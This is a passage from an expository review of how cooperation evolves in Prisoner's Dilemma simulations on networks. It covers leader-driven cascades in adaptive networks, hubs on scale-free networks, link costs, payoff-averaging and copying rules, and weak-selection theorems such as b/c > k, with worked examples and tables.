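The speed of rewiring affected how often cascades happened. With p close to 1, the leader was usually the richest agent throughout and the network settled quickly. With p around 0.05 and a high T, the leader gained links so slowly that defectors sometimes overtook it, and a large cascade followed each time. Zimmermann and colleagues show one run for each setting in the slower regimes. The run with T = 1.75 and p = 0.01 ended in total defection.

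In these runs the leader's payoff and the level of cooperation rise and fall together, but this is weak evidence that the leader controls cooperation. A leader's payoff is a count of its cooperating neighbours, so any general fall in cooperation tends to reduce it. The order of events is better evidence, because a defector overtook the leader before most of the population defected.

Sudden collapses of cooperation also occur in other adaptive models, so a collapse alone does not show that a leader has fallen. Zschaler, Traulsen and Gross (2009), in *A homoclinic route to asymptotic full cooperation in adaptive networks*, found long periods of strong cooperation interrupted by sudden episodes in which most agents defected. They explain the route to full cooperation by an intrinsic mechanism in the dynamics, which gives cooperators no initial advantage.

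### Forcing the leader to defect

The payoff comparisons predict that a leader's switch to defection does far more damage than an ordinary agent's. At T = 1.7, a leader with 56 cooperating neighbours would earn about 95 by defecting. None of these neighbours could see a richer cooperator, so all 56 would copy the leader. A conformist with eight cooperating neighbours would earn 13.6 by defecting, and any neighbour that could see a richer cooperator would keep cooperating.

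In a run with T = 1.7, Eguíluz and colleagues kept the network fixed for the first 200 steps and made it fully adaptive after that. At step 500, when the network had reached a steady state, they forced the absolute leader to defect. Cooperation swung widely before the network settled into a new cooperative state. The 2004 article shows a run with the same settings and intervention, probably the same run.

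In 2001 Zimmermann and colleagues switched the leader in a different run, with T = 1.75 and p = 0.05, about 20 steps after the network had settled. Large cascades followed, and cooperation again recovered. Zimmermann and colleagues had already reported in 2000 that a slight disturbance could cause such oscillations when both p and T were high enough.

There is less evidence on ordinary agents. The 2001 paper reports that switching a non-leader usually caused only a short disturbance, whereas switching a leader could cause global cascades. It does not report the number of trials for either case or how often a leader's switch did little harm. The published evidence for the leader test is therefore two or three individual runs, and the comparison with other agents is based on a verbal summary. It is believable that switching a leader causes more disturbance, because the copying rule almost guarantees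 it, but the size of the difference is unknown.

Two runs are also a small sample because the outcome can depend on when the switch happens. *Prisoners' dilemma in real-world acquaintance networks* found in simulations that random switches by high-degree agents probably caused jumps between different levels of cooperation. The effect of a switch depended heavily on what the other agents were doing at the time.

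A better test would repeat the intervention many times. *Detecting the Collapse of Cooperation in Evolving Networks* (2016) added a single defector to a fully cooperative network in repeated trials and recorded the fraction in which cooperation collapsed. In its model, newcomers copy existing agents, favouring those with high payoffs, and randomly chosen agents disappear. Applying the same procedure separately to leaders and to conformists would give two probabilities to compare.

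Forcing a leader to defect both removes a cooperator that others were copying and creates the richest defector in the network, so even many runs cannot separate the two effects. The 2001 figures for T = 1.75 roughly suggest that the new defector matters more at first. There were about 1,400 links between defectors and cooperators, or 0.14 per cooperator, so the leader's 57 neighbours would have had about eight exploiters in total if these were spread evenly. The real number may be higher, because exploiters can settle only beside cooperators that have a richer cooperator to copy. If the leader disappeared, only the neighbours with exploiters would be at immediate risk, though defection could spread from them. When the leader defects, all 57 follow it in the next round. Simulations that delete hubs from fixed networks come closer to isolating the loss of the cooperator.

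### What the recoveries imply

Cooperation returned in both runs with different settings, so it did not depend on one particular agent cooperating throughout. The papers do not report whether the agent that was forced to defect became the leader again.

The recoveries do not show whether cooperation needs any leader at all, because the recovered network must have an absolute leader whether that agent rebuilt cooperation or merely emerged along with it. The growth inequality does explain how a rich survivor could rebuild cooperation, and the 2001 run that recovered from near-total defection fits this explanation.

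In *Dynamic instabilities induced by asymmetric influence*, Kim, Trusina and colleagues studied a model without rewiring. They placed 1,024 agents on a square lattice and gave one of them extra one-way links, through which about a fifth of the population could copy it. The influential agent responded only to its local neighbours. Agents compared average payoffs, so having many links did not directly make an agent wealthier. Occasionally, an agent switched strategy at random.

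With T = 1.3, about 76% of the agents cooperated. This level was fairly steady without the influential agent, but with it, cooperation sometimes fell suddenly. These drops typically began when the influential agent defected while seven of its eight neighbours cooperated. Its average payoff was then 7 × 1.3 / 8 = 1.14, above the maximum of 1 that a cooperator can average. Kim and colleagues averaged about a thousand of these drops and found a steep fall followed by a slower, exponential recovery with a time constant of about 4.4 steps.

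They also ran a version in which the influential agent always defected, and the pattern was much the same. Cooperation could recover repeatedly even though the most influential agent never cooperated. In this model, then, an influential agent can bring cooperation down without being needed to restore it. This result doesn't carry over directly to the adaptive model, where agents compare accumulated payoffs and cooperators do not form compact blocks.

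*Dynamic instability of cooperation due to diverse activity patterns* (2015) describes the same asymmetry on scale-free networks. Cooperation drops suddenly when a cooperative hub starts defecting, and it recovers more slowly after the hub cooperates again. Cooperators in that model have to form compact clusters before they can spread, which defectors don't need to do.

### Random errors

In the original model, agents never make mistakes once the network has settled. In 2001, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether the cooperative state would survive mistakes by making randomly chosen agents spontaneously change strategy. When these changes were rare enough, cooperative leaders remained dominant for nearly all values of T between 1 and 2. More frequent changes made total defection more likely, and above a certain T, which depended on the amount of noise, the network always reached it. In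 their 2004 article, they report that continuous noise weakened cooperation by setting off cascades. Neither paper states the error rates or the number of runs behind these results.

The effect of an error rate should depend on how quickly the network can recover. Suppose that each agent switches by mistake with probability 0.1% per step. In a population of 10,000, an average of ten agents will switch per step, but any particular leader will switch only about once in 1,000 steps. The model takes about 10 steps to settle from its random start at p = 1, and about 1,000 at p = 0.01. If recovery takes similar times, a network that rewires quickly would spend most of its time in a cooperative state, while one that rewires slowly would often lose its new leader before it recovered. Mistakes by other well-connected cooperators would make large cascades more frequent. If a switch by any of ten agents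 could start one, a large cascade would begin about every 100 steps.

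## Simulations on fixed networks that already contain hubs

On a fixed network, cooperating does not affect how many links a node has. If the modeller also assigns strategies at random, a hub is as likely as any other node to start as a defector. Any later tendency of hubs to cooperate must then come from their position in the network.

### Scale-free networks and more equal ones

Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco published the best-known simulations of this kind in 2005, in *Scale-free networks provide a unifying framework for the emergence of cooperation*. They set R = 1 and P = S = 0, varied T between 1 and 2, and compared scale-free networks with regular ones, in which every agent has the same number of links. On regular networks, cooperation fell steeply as T rose. On scale-free networks built by the Barabási–Albert method, cooperators outnumbered defectors over the whole range.

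The Barabási–Albert method adds agents one at a time. Each newcomer links to a fixed number of existing agents and is more likely to choose those with many links. With 10,000 agents and two links per newcomer, about half the agents end up with only two links, while the best-connected agent has roughly 200, far more than the leaders had in the adaptive model.

Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, varied S as well as T. Their networks had 10,000 agents and a mean degree of 4, and half the agents cooperated at the start. They ran each simulation for 10,000 steps, measured cooperation over the next 1,000, and averaged the results of 100 simulations for each network type and pair of payoffs.

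The copying rule is looser than imitate-the-best. Each agent x picks one neighbour y at random. If y earned more, x copies it with probability

(Uᵧ − Uₓ) / (k × D),

where k is the larger of the two agents' degrees and D is the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs possible in a single game. An agent never copies a poorer neighbour, but it often fails to copy the richest one.

When every agent was linked to every other, defectors took over. Some cooperators survived on random networks, and scale-free networks supported more cooperation. The size of this increase depended on which agents the hubs were linked to. Santos and colleagues took Barabási–Albert networks and repeatedly swapped the ends of pairs of links, which changed who was linked to whom without changing any agent's degree. On these shuffled networks, a high T did little harm, but a negative S still strongly deterred cooperation.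 On the original networks, cooperators dominated at every T tested and withstood a more negative S.

The original networks do better because the oldest agents have the most links and tend to be linked to one another. Cooperating hubs can therefore support each other, much as neighbouring cooperators do on a lattice. Santos and colleagues found the same results in populations of 100 to 100,000, although chance made the outcome less clear-cut in the smallest. Letting agents update one at a time made no qualitative difference.

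### A hub with ten neighbours

Suppose a hub has ten neighbours that have no other links, and that T = 1.75 and P = S = 0. A cooperating hub earns 1 from each cooperating neighbour, and each defecting neighbour earns 1.75 from the hub. A defecting hub earns 1.75 from each cooperating neighbour, and all its neighbours earn nothing. Here k × D is 10 × 1.75 = 17.5. If a cooperating hub earns 5, a defecting neighbour copies it with probability (5 − 1.75)/17.5, or 19%.

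| Cooperating neighbours | Cooperating hub's payoff | Chance that a defecting neighbour copies it | Defecting hub's payoff | Chance that a cooperating neighbour copies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1% | 3.5 | 20% |
| 5 | 5 | 19% | 8.75 | 50% |
| 8 | 8 | 36% | 14 | 80% |
| 10 | 10 | none left | 17.5 | 100% |

Suppose five of the ten neighbours cooperate at the start. If the hub cooperates, about one of the five defectors copies it in the first step. Each new cooperator adds 1 to the hub's payoff, which makes the remaining defectors more likely to copy it. No neighbour has a higher payoff than the hub, so the hub keeps cooperating and ends with a payoff of 10.

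If the hub defects, it starts with a higher payoff, 8.75, and converts its neighbours faster. About half of the five cooperators defect in the first step, and each defection lowers the hub's payoff by 1.75. The payoff reaches zero once all five have defected.

A cooperating hub still needs enough cooperating neighbours at the start. With only one, it earns 1, less than any of its defecting neighbours, and it will eventually copy one of them. A negative S makes this worse because the hub loses payoff to every defecting neighbour. At S = −0.5, the hub with five cooperating neighbours earns 2.5 instead of 5, and the chance that a defecting neighbour copies it falls from 19% to 3%. A hub has many neighbours that may defect, which helps explain why a negative S reduced cooperation more than a high T did in the simulations.

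### Links between hubs

In the isolated star, a defecting hub that has converted all its neighbours stays a defector, because none of them earns more than it does. It can switch only by copying a cooperator that earns more, and on a Barabási–Albert network this cooperator is often another hub.

Szabó and Fáth analyse two linked hubs, a cooperator X and a defector Y. Suppose each has ten other neighbours, five of which cooperate. At T = 1.75, X earns 5 and Y earns 10.5, which includes 1.75 from X.

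X picks Y for comparison only one time in eleven, so its chance of copying Y in the first step is less than 3%. Each of Y's five cooperating neighbours other than X copies Y with probability 55%. After one step, Y has lost almost three of these five on average and X has gained almost one cooperating neighbour, so the two hubs earn about the same. Once all of X's other neighbours cooperate and all of Y's defect, X earns 10 and Y earns 1.75. Y then has about a 4% chance per step of copying X.

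Y's neighbours do not immediately copy its switch to cooperation, because each earns 1.75 by exploiting Y, while Y earns only 1, from X. At least one of them has to start cooperating for some other reason before the rest will copy Y, and until then Y may return to defection. Szabó and Fáth allow for this by letting the hubs' other neighbours sometimes copy one another, to represent the influence of the wider network.

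With the same starting strategies, imitate-the-best leads to total defection. X copies Y in the first step because Y has the highest payoff of X's neighbours. In that same step, X's ten other neighbours all copy X's earlier cooperation. X now earns 17.5 by defecting, and one step later they all copy its defection. Under the looser rule, X usually keeps cooperating because it compares itself with one neighbour at a time, and by the time it picks Y, Y probably no longer earns more than X.

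Larger simulations confirm that links between hubs matter. Szabó and Fáth report that cooperation disappears when modellers remove these links. *Prisoner's dilemma in structured scale-free networks* (2009) finds less cooperation in networks where other agents separate the hubs. These agents keep switching strategy. When one cooperates, a defecting hub exploits it and then converts it back to defection. The defecting hub thus keeps receiving some payoff and never compares itself directly with a cooperating hub.

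But links between hubs can also spread defection. *Scale-free networks may not necessarily witness cooperation* (2021) concludes that hubs alone do not ensure cooperation and that one defecting hub can endanger it.

### Agents that stop changing strategy

On these networks, the overall level of cooperation can be steady while individual agents keep switching between cooperation and defection. In *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies*, Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues (2007) looked at which agents switch, using R = 1, P = S = 0 and the same copying rule as Santos and Pacheco on networks of 4,000 agents with a mean degree of 4. Once cooperation had levelled off, they followed every agent for another 10,000 steps. Some agents cooperated throughout, some defected throughout, and the rest switched at least once. Over a wide range of T, the switchers were the largest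 group.

On scale-free (Barabási–Albert) networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single connected cluster that contained the hubs, while the permanent defectors were scattered across several clusters. On random networks, the permanent cooperators formed a single cluster only at low T and split into several as T rose, leaving more of them next to switchers. Random networks had more permanent cooperators when T was just above 1, but scale-free networks had more at moderate and high T. Permanent cooperators had disappeared from random networks by T = 2, while every scale-free network still had some when T was slightly above 2.

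The hubs last because their many cooperating neighbours give them high payoffs. A cooperator with n cooperating neighbours is safe as long as no defector next to it has more than n/T cooperating neighbours. At T = 1.75, a hub with 35 cooperating neighbours is safe from any defector that has 20 or fewer, whereas a cooperator with two is at risk from a defector that also has two. As T rose, the cluster lost its outer members first, and the hubs kept cooperating until the cluster vanished.

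If centrality means degree, this is stronger evidence than the adaptive model provides that central agents cooperate more. Strategies were independent of degree at the start and no agent could gain a link, so being a hub led agents to cooperate, not the other way round.

The pattern also appears in less extreme networks. *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* varied networks gradually from random to scale-free and found that cooperation rose smoothly as degrees became more unequal. But the pattern depends on how the network formed. If a network grows while its agents are already playing, and newcomers prefer to link to agents with high payoffs, defectors can hold some of the hubs in the finished network, although cooperation can still be high.

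### Choosing which agents start as cooperators

Hubs may cooperate permanently without making others cooperate, so a more direct test of their influence is to change who cooperates at the start. *Influence of initial distributions on robust cooperation in evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma* compares scale-free networks in which the first cooperators are the best-connected agents, the least-connected agents or a random selection. Cooperation was most robust, and settled fastest, when it started on the hubs. In that case, cooperators came to dominate at every T and every initial share of defectors tested.

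Cooperators did better when placed on hubs than when the same number were placed elsewhere, so their placement must have affected what other agents went on to do. But hubs are mostly linked to each other, so placing cooperators on them changes both how well connected the cooperators are and how closely they are clustered. The comparison also changes the strategies of many hubs at once, so it can't measure the influence of any one hub, whereas simulations that delete or control particular hubs can.

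The order in which agents settle also suggests that hubs lead. In *Participation costs dismiss the advantage of heterogeneous networks in evolution of cooperation*, Masuda (2007) counted how often agents changed strategy on Barabási–Albert networks of 5,000 agents with a mean degree of 8. Hubs settled on cooperation early, while agents with few links changed strategy more often. This is weaker evidence than the changed starting positions, because hubs would switch less often even if they did not lead. They tend to have higher payoffs than their neighbours, and under this rule an agent never copies a neighbour with a lower payoff.

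### Being copied without being a hub

Zhihai Rong, Zhi-Xi Wu and colleagues found in *Heterogeneous cooperative leadership structure emerging from random regular graphs* (2019) that some agents can attract far more copying than others even if everyone has the same number of links. They drew an arrow from each agent to the neighbour it copied most often, and they call the resulting map the learning skeleton. A few agents received many more arrows than the rest, and agents that spent more time cooperating were more likely to be among them. They call these much-copied agents leaders, a looser use of the word than in the adaptive model, where a leader must also earn more than all its neighbours.

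AIP Publishing announced the study in 2019 under a causal title, *Prisoner’s Dilemma Game Reveals Cooperation Leads to Leadership*, but the measure is a correlation, and Rong calls the work a "correlation analysis" in the announcement. Cooperating for longer may well attract followers, but gaining followers can also make an agent cooperate for longer, because a cooperator earns R from each neighbour that copies it, which raises its payoff and makes it less likely to switch. An agent's surroundings could also explain both. An agent in the middle of a cluster of cooperators earns a high payoff, so it has little reason to defect and its neighbours have good reason to copy it. To separate these explanations, a modeller could make randomly chosen agents cooperate for longer and count how many followers they gain.

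### Comparison with the adaptive model

In the scale-free simulations, as in the adaptive model, agents add up their payoffs over all their links and copy only neighbours that earned more. Both assumptions favour hubs. Masuda finds that hubs lose their advantage if each link reduces an agent's payoff by enough, and *Social hierarchy promotes the cooperation prevalence* (2020) finds less cooperation when payoffs are divided by degree. Whether people copy higher-earning neighbours at all has to be tested in experiments.

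The main difference from the adaptive model is that players on a fixed network cannot gain links by cooperating. With R = 1 and S = 0, a cooperating hub with ten links can never earn more than 10, a limit that leaders in the adaptive model don't have.

In the adaptive model, a defecting hub may lose its links along with its income, but on a fixed network it loses only the income. If it later copies a richer cooperator, it still has all its links, and it can become a cooperating hub once enough of its neighbours cooperate.

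Santos and colleagues call the fixed network a limitation of their model and leave open whether agents that choose their partners would ever produce scale-free networks. Agents did not produce them under the rewiring rule of Zimmermann and colleagues. The fixed-network results therefore show that hubs can come to cooperate even when they have their links from the start, but not that hubs with as few links as the adaptive model's leaders could sustain cooperation on a fixed network.

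## Simulations and theorems that change how payoffs are counted and strategies copied

The hubs' advantage in the scale-free simulations depends on counting each agent's total payoff and on agents copying neighbours with higher payoffs. Changing either assumption can remove the advantage, even on the same network.

### A cost for every link

Maintaining a relationship usually takes time or money. Masuda charged each agent a participation cost, h, for every link, whichever strategy it played. With R = 1 and P = S = 0, a cooperator then earns 1 − h from a cooperating neighbour, a defector earns T − h from one, and either earns −h from a defecting neighbour. The participation cost does not change the temptation to defect, because defecting against a cooperator still earns T − 1 more than cooperating.

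On regular random networks the cost had no effect, since every agent paid the same total. On scale-free networks with the same mean degree of 8, it had a large effect. When h was below 0.24, the best-connected agents were the richest, and cooperation was more common than on the regular networks. At h = 0.3 this was true only for T up to 1.4, and at h = 0.6 only up to 1.1. At h = 1 cooperation was no longer more common on the scale-free networks.

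When h was 0.24 or higher, agents with many links earned less than agents with few and changed strategy more often, so strategies now spread from the poorly connected to the well connected. When h was above about 2, agents with few links could keep their initial strategies for more than 300,000 generations. Masuda measured cooperation after 5,000 generations, when about half the population was still cooperating, but this level mostly reflected the starting mix of strategies.

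The hub with ten neighbours from the previous section illustrates the problem. Suppose again that T = 1.75, that five of the neighbours cooperate and that none of them has any other links. A cooperating hub earns 5 − 10h and a defecting neighbour earns 1.75 − h, so the hub earns more only if h is below 0.36. With nine cooperating neighbours, the limit rises to about 0.8. At h = 1 the hub can't earn more however many neighbours cooperate, because a link between two cooperators is then worth nothing to either of them.

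Charging h subtracts the same constant from all four payoffs. This changes nothing in a population that mixes at random, but on a network with hubs, payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can give a different result from 2, 0, −2 and −3, even though the differences between payoffs are the same in both sets. In simulations with R = 1 and P = S = 0, therefore, nobody can lose by having another link, an assumption that papers usually don't discuss.

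The adaptive model makes the same assumption. On its figures for T = 1.75, the average leader would still have a higher payoff than the best-connected defector until h reached about 0.78. But the cost would also have applied while the network was forming, when the leader's margin was much smaller. Masuda did not test networks whose links could change.

Other ways of assigning the cost of cooperation can help hubs. *Population Structure Induces a Symmetry Breaking Favoring the Emergence of Cooperation* compares cooperators that incur the full cost in every game with cooperators that split one fixed cost evenly among their games.

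Its simulations on scale-free networks produced far more cooperation when each cooperator's total cost was fixed, so that a hub with ten links incurs the cost once instead of ten times.

### From total to average payoffs

Dividing payoffs by the number of links hurts a cooperating hub more than a moderate cost does. The table compares the methods for the same hub with five cooperating neighbours, using the copying rule from the scale-free simulations.

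| Payoff | Cooperating hub | Defecting neighbour | Chance that the neighbour copies the hub | Chance that the hub copies the neighbour if it picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 5 | 1.75 | 19% | 0% |
| Total, h = 0.3 | 2 | 1.45 | 3% | 0% |
| Total, h = 0.6 | −1 | 1.15 | 0% | 12% |
| Total, h = 1 | −5 | 0.75 | 0% | 33% |
| Average | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0% | 71% |

When payoffs are averaged, the cooperating hub never begins to convert its neighbours, because a cooperator can average at most 1 and the defecting neighbour already has 1.75. A defecting hub averages 0.875 while its cooperating neighbours earn nothing, and each of them copies it with probability 50%, the same as with total payoffs.

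Maciejewski, Fu and Hauert (2014), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Populations with Heterogenous Structures*, point out that averaging payoffs makes agents in different positions play different games. In the donation game on this star, a cooperating neighbour loses c and raises the hub's average payoff by only b/10. The hub loses c/10 per neighbour and gives each of them the full b. The hub therefore gives up little to cooperate, while the other agents, who are the majority, give up a lot for the small benefit they provide.

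On a scale-free network the hub's neighbours have other links, so a cooperating hub can still earn more than some defectors. If 80% of its neighbours cooperate, its average payoff is 0.8, which is more than a defector gets when fewer than 46% of its neighbours cooperate. Cooperators can therefore survive by clustering together, as they do on a lattice, but having extra links doesn't help them.

Szolnoki, Perc and Danku (2007), in *Towards effective payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma game on scale-free networks*, moved from one method to the other in small steps. They gave each agent the payoff

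α × total + (1 − α) × average,

and varied α from 1 to 0 on networks with a mean degree of 4. With total payoffs (α = 1), cooperators dominated for all T between 1 and 2. As α fell, so did cooperation, and with average payoffs (α = 0) it almost died out once T passed 1.2, much as on regular networks.

At T = 1.5, agents with few links turned to defection first as α fell, while the hubs remained mostly cooperators until α was close to zero. Strategies kept spreading from better-connected agents to less-connected ones at every positive α, and reversed direction only at zero. The hubs' payoffs may explain this. A cooperating hub with 100 links, half of them to cooperators, has a payoff of 0.5 + 49.5α, while a defector whose only link is to this hub has 1.75 whatever α is. The hub has the higher payoff once α exceeds 0.025, whereas a hub with ten links, half of them to cooperators, needs an α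 of 0.28.

For small values of α, central agents cooperate more than others, yet most of the population defects. Szolnoki and colleagues attribute this to how often the hubs switch strategies. The hubs keep returning to cooperation, but do not cooperate long enough for their neighbours to copy them.

With total payoffs, hubs do seem to spread their strategy to other nodes. In one run at T = 1.5, the last defecting hub switched to cooperation at about step 16,000. The defectors around it soon followed, and cooperation in the whole network rose sharply. This is weaker evidence than forcing the hub to switch would give, but the order of events is consistent with the hub leading the change.

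### Copying rules on the same networks

*How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (Cimini and Sánchez, 2014) held the networks constant and varied the rule by which agents revise their strategies. The simulations used a lattice, a random network, a scale-free network, two real communication networks and a population that mixed at random. Each agent cooperated with some probability, initially drawn at random between 0 and 1, and revised this probability every ten rounds. T was 1.5, and S was either 0 or −0.5.

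The last column of the table below gives their answer for six of the seven rules. The middle columns give the chance, under each rule, that each agent in the star with five cooperating neighbours changes strategy when it next revises. They use total payoffs and allow only two strategies, always cooperate and always defect.

| Rule | Defecting neighbour starts to cooperate | Cooperating hub starts to defect | Did the network affect cooperation? |
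|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Pick a neighbour, copy in proportion to the payoff gap | 19% | 0% | Yes |
| Pick a neighbour, noisy comparison with K = 2 | 84% | 8% | Yes |
| Choose among itself and all neighbours in proportion to payoff | 74% | 47% | Yes |
| Copy a random neighbour | 100% | 50% | No |
| Best response to the neighbours' last moves | 0% | 100% | No |

The seventh rule, under which agents learn only from their own payoffs, also produced the same level of cooperation on every network. The network affected cooperation only when agents compared their payoffs with their neighbours' payoffs.

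Even among the payoff-comparing rules, hubs were not always important. With S = 0, both rules that pick a single neighbour produced the most cooperation on scale-free networks, where more than half of all moves were cooperative. With S = −0.5, these rules usually led to total defection, apart from small groups around hubs. The two rules that consider all neighbours at once also supported cooperation on lattices, which have no hubs. These averages come from only ten runs per combination, so small differences between networks mean little.

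When agents copied a random neighbour, average cooperation stayed near its starting level of one half, although hubs still have influence under this rule. Allen, Lippner and colleagues (2016), in *Evolutionary dynamics on any population structure*, show that if payoffs play no part, the probability that one agent's strategy eventually takes over the network is that agent's share of all link ends. On the ten-neighbour star, this is 1/2 for the hub and 1/20 for each neighbour. A hub spreads defection as effectively as cooperation, so the two effects cancel out when strategies are assigned at random.

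Under best response, an agent instead chooses the move that would have earned the highest payoff against its neighbours' last moves. In a strict Prisoner's Dilemma that move is always defection, however many links the agent has. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) reports that this rule suppresses the effect of network structure across a wide range of games, with one relevant exception.

Agents that look further ahead can behave differently. *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties* finds that, if the return from cooperating is high enough and agents rarely revise, a lone cooperator with k links converts the whole population with a probability of about 1 − 1/(k + 1). This is the chance that one of its k neighbours revises before it does, and it comes to 67% for an agent with two links and 91% for one with ten. A hub is the best place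 to start cooperation in this model because it has more neighbours who could revise first, not because of its wealth.

Gracia-Lázaro, Cuesta and colleagues (2012), in *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, based the rules for their simulated agents on how people had behaved in an earlier experiment. Some agents mostly cooperated and some mostly defected. The rest responded to their own last move and to the fraction f of their neighbours that had just cooperated. After cooperating, they cooperated again with probability 0.38 + 0.62f, and after defecting they cooperated with probability 0.15 − 0.1f. If half the neighbours had cooperated, these probabilities were 69% and 10%.

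In populations of 10,000, average cooperation was the same on a lattice, a random network and a scale-free network. The network affected only how payoffs were distributed and, slightly, how quickly cooperation settled. Under this rule, a hub counts the same as any other neighbour, however high its payoff. The simulations did not test placing the agents that mostly cooperate on the hubs, where more neighbours would respond to them.

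### Weak selection and the rule b/c > k

Exact theorems exist for weak selection, where payoffs only slightly affect copying. An agent with payoff f has a weight of 1 + δf, where δ is close to zero, and others copy it in proportion to its weight. Suppose δ = 0.01 and an agent must choose between copying a neighbour that earned 5 and one that earned nothing. It copies the richer one with probability 1.05/2.05, or about 51%, compared with 100% under imitate-the-best.

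Most of the theorems use death-birth updating. At each step, one randomly chosen agent replaces its strategy with a neighbour's. It picks each neighbour with probability proportional to that neighbour's weight and ignores its own payoff. The process starts with a single cooperator in a random position and continues until all N agents play the same strategy. If payoffs had no effect, cooperation would take over with probability 1/N, so selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than 1/N.

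Being favoured by selection is a much weaker condition than sustaining cooperation in most of a population. Among 100 agents, a cooperator that selection favours can still fail to take over almost 99% of the time.

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found that on large regular networks, where every agent has k links, selection favours cooperation when

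b/c > k.

Meng, Cornelius and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, give an intuitive explanation. When a cooperator and a defector both have a chance of being copied by the same neighbour, the cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, because strategies spread locally. The cooperator gains an extra benefit b from that neighbour but bears a cost c for each of its own k neighbours, so it earns more than the defector if b exceeds kc. With eight links per agent, the benefit of a cooperative act must be more than eight times its cost.

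The outcome depends on the order of events. In birth-death updating, the model first picks an agent, favouring those with high payoffs, and then copies its strategy to a random neighbour. A cooperator now competes directly with the neighbours it has just helped. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* (2026) notes that weak selection then does not favour cooperation on any regular network whose links all have equal weight.

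### What the general formula implies for hubs

Allen and colleagues extended the death-birth result to any network. Their method traces each agent's strategy back through the agents that passed it on. These lines of descent are random walks on the network, and two agents must share a strategy if their lines meet before reaching the start of the process. Let tₙ be the average time that two such walks take to meet when they begin at opposite ends of an n-step random walk. The longer this time, the less likely the two agents are to share a strategy. With average payoffs, selection favours cooperation when

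b(t₃ − t₁) > c·t₂.

A cooperator's competitors are two steps away, because they are the other neighbours of the agent that might copy it. The left side measures how much more help the cooperator receives from its own neighbours, one step away, than its competitors receive from theirs, three steps away. The right side reflects the cost, which the cooperator always pays but its competitors pay only when they cooperate too. If t₃ is greater than t₁, the critical benefit-to-cost ratio is

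(b/c)* = t₂ / (t₃ − t₁).

On a regular network of 1,000 agents with four links each, t₁ = 999, t₂ = 998 and t₃ = 1,247. The critical ratio is 998/248, or 4.02, which is very close to k = 4.

On a single star, t₃ equals t₁, so no benefit is large enough to favour cooperation. When the hub revises its strategy, it copies one of its neighbours. All of them have received the same amount from the hub, but those that cooperated have paid c, so the hub is slightly less likely to copy them. When a neighbour revises, it can copy only the hub. The total-payoff version of the formula gives the same result.

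Maciejewski and colleagues, by contrast, found that a star could support cooperation with total payoffs but not with average ones. In their model an agent compares a neighbour's payoff with its own, so a rich hub seldom copies a poorer neighbour. Under death-birth updating, the hub's own payoff does not protect it in this way. A cooperating hub on a star therefore needs both total payoffs and a copying rule that takes its own payoff into account to have this protection.

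As in the scale-free simulations, links between hubs change the result. When two stars are linked at their hubs, the critical ratio becomes 5/2 if each star is large, and about 2.67 if each hub has ten other neighbours. A hub can now copy the other hub, whose payoff depends on a different group of neighbours. When many large stars have all their hubs linked to one another, the ratio falls to 3/2, which is below the mean degree of 2.

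These networks were carefully chosen, and more typical ones support cooperation less well. Allen and colleagues calculated the critical ratio for 1.3 million random networks of 100 to 150 agents, generated by ten methods that included Barabási–Albert. Selection could favour cooperation on 71% of them, and the critical ratio was always above the mean degree. *Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (2025) likewise states that regular networks have lower critical ratios than networks with unequal degrees and the same mean degree.

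A rough approximation replaces k with the average degree of a neighbour. Suppose 90% of agents have four links and 10% have 40, and that they link without regard to degree. The mean degree is 7.6, but the average neighbour has about 23 links because hubs are neighbours of so many agents. By this approximation, the benefit of cooperation must be about 23 times its cost, roughly three times the ratio needed on a regular network with the same number of links. The approximation can be very inaccurate, though. Allen and colleagues found networks with identical lists of degrees but different critical ratios.

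Strong ties between pairs, rather than hubs, helped cooperation most in their calculations. If every agent has ten partners and one tie is ten times as strong as each of the others, the critical ratio on a large network is 3.3 instead of 10.

The theorems are consistent with the scale-free simulations, where the starting mix, total payoffs and copying rule let hubs earn high payoffs and spread their strategies. Results differ under other combinations of these conditions. *Protected domains and cooperative invasion on weighted networks* cites a proof that certain growing networks can favour cooperation at any b/c above 1 when agents use total payoffs. *Social influence on complex networks as a perturbation to individual behavior* (2025) finds that, when agents compare themselves with one neighbour at a time, unequal degrees help cooperation if outside events often change agents' strategies.

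### Hubs that rarely change their minds

The standard theorems assume that all agents update their strategies equally often. Meng and colleagues let the rate vary between agents but kept average payoffs and weak selection. Their networks had about 100 agents and a mean degree of 6. At equal rates, scale-free networks had the highest critical ratio of the four types tested, and lattices had the lowest. When each agent's rate was inversely proportional to its degree, the order reversed, and the ratio for many networks with unequal degrees fell below the mean degree. When hubs updated more often, scale-free networks were even worse for cooperation than at equal rates.

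The ten-neighbour star shows the mechanism. Once the hub becomes a cooperator, each neighbour will cooperate when it next revises, because it has only the hub to copy. If all players revise at equal rates, each neighbour has an even chance of revising before the hub does, so on average five of the ten will have switched to cooperation by the hub's next revision. That average rises to about nine if the hub revises a tenth as often as each neighbour, and falls below one if it revises ten times as often. A slow hub is therefore likely to have mostly cooperating neighbours when it next chooses one to copy.

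Hubs were also slow to change strategy in the scale-free simulations with total payoffs, but there the reason was that they seldom had a richer neighbour to copy. The result of Meng and colleagues suggests that a hub's slowness to change can support cooperation even when the hub isn't wealthy.

Wang (2026), in *Dynamical heterogeneity reverses structural suppression of cooperation*, reaches a similar conclusion by varying how much weight agents give to their own payoffs and how many neighbours they consult. Cooperation increased when hubs gave more weight to their own payoffs and consulted more neighbours. Rearranging the weights on a regular network made no difference. Under weak selection, an agent that gives a weight of 0.9 to its own payoff keeps its strategy about nine times in ten, so a hub with this weight is also slow to change. But when agents on average gave little weight to their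 own payoffs, cooperation did slightly better if hubs gave less weight to theirs than other agents did.

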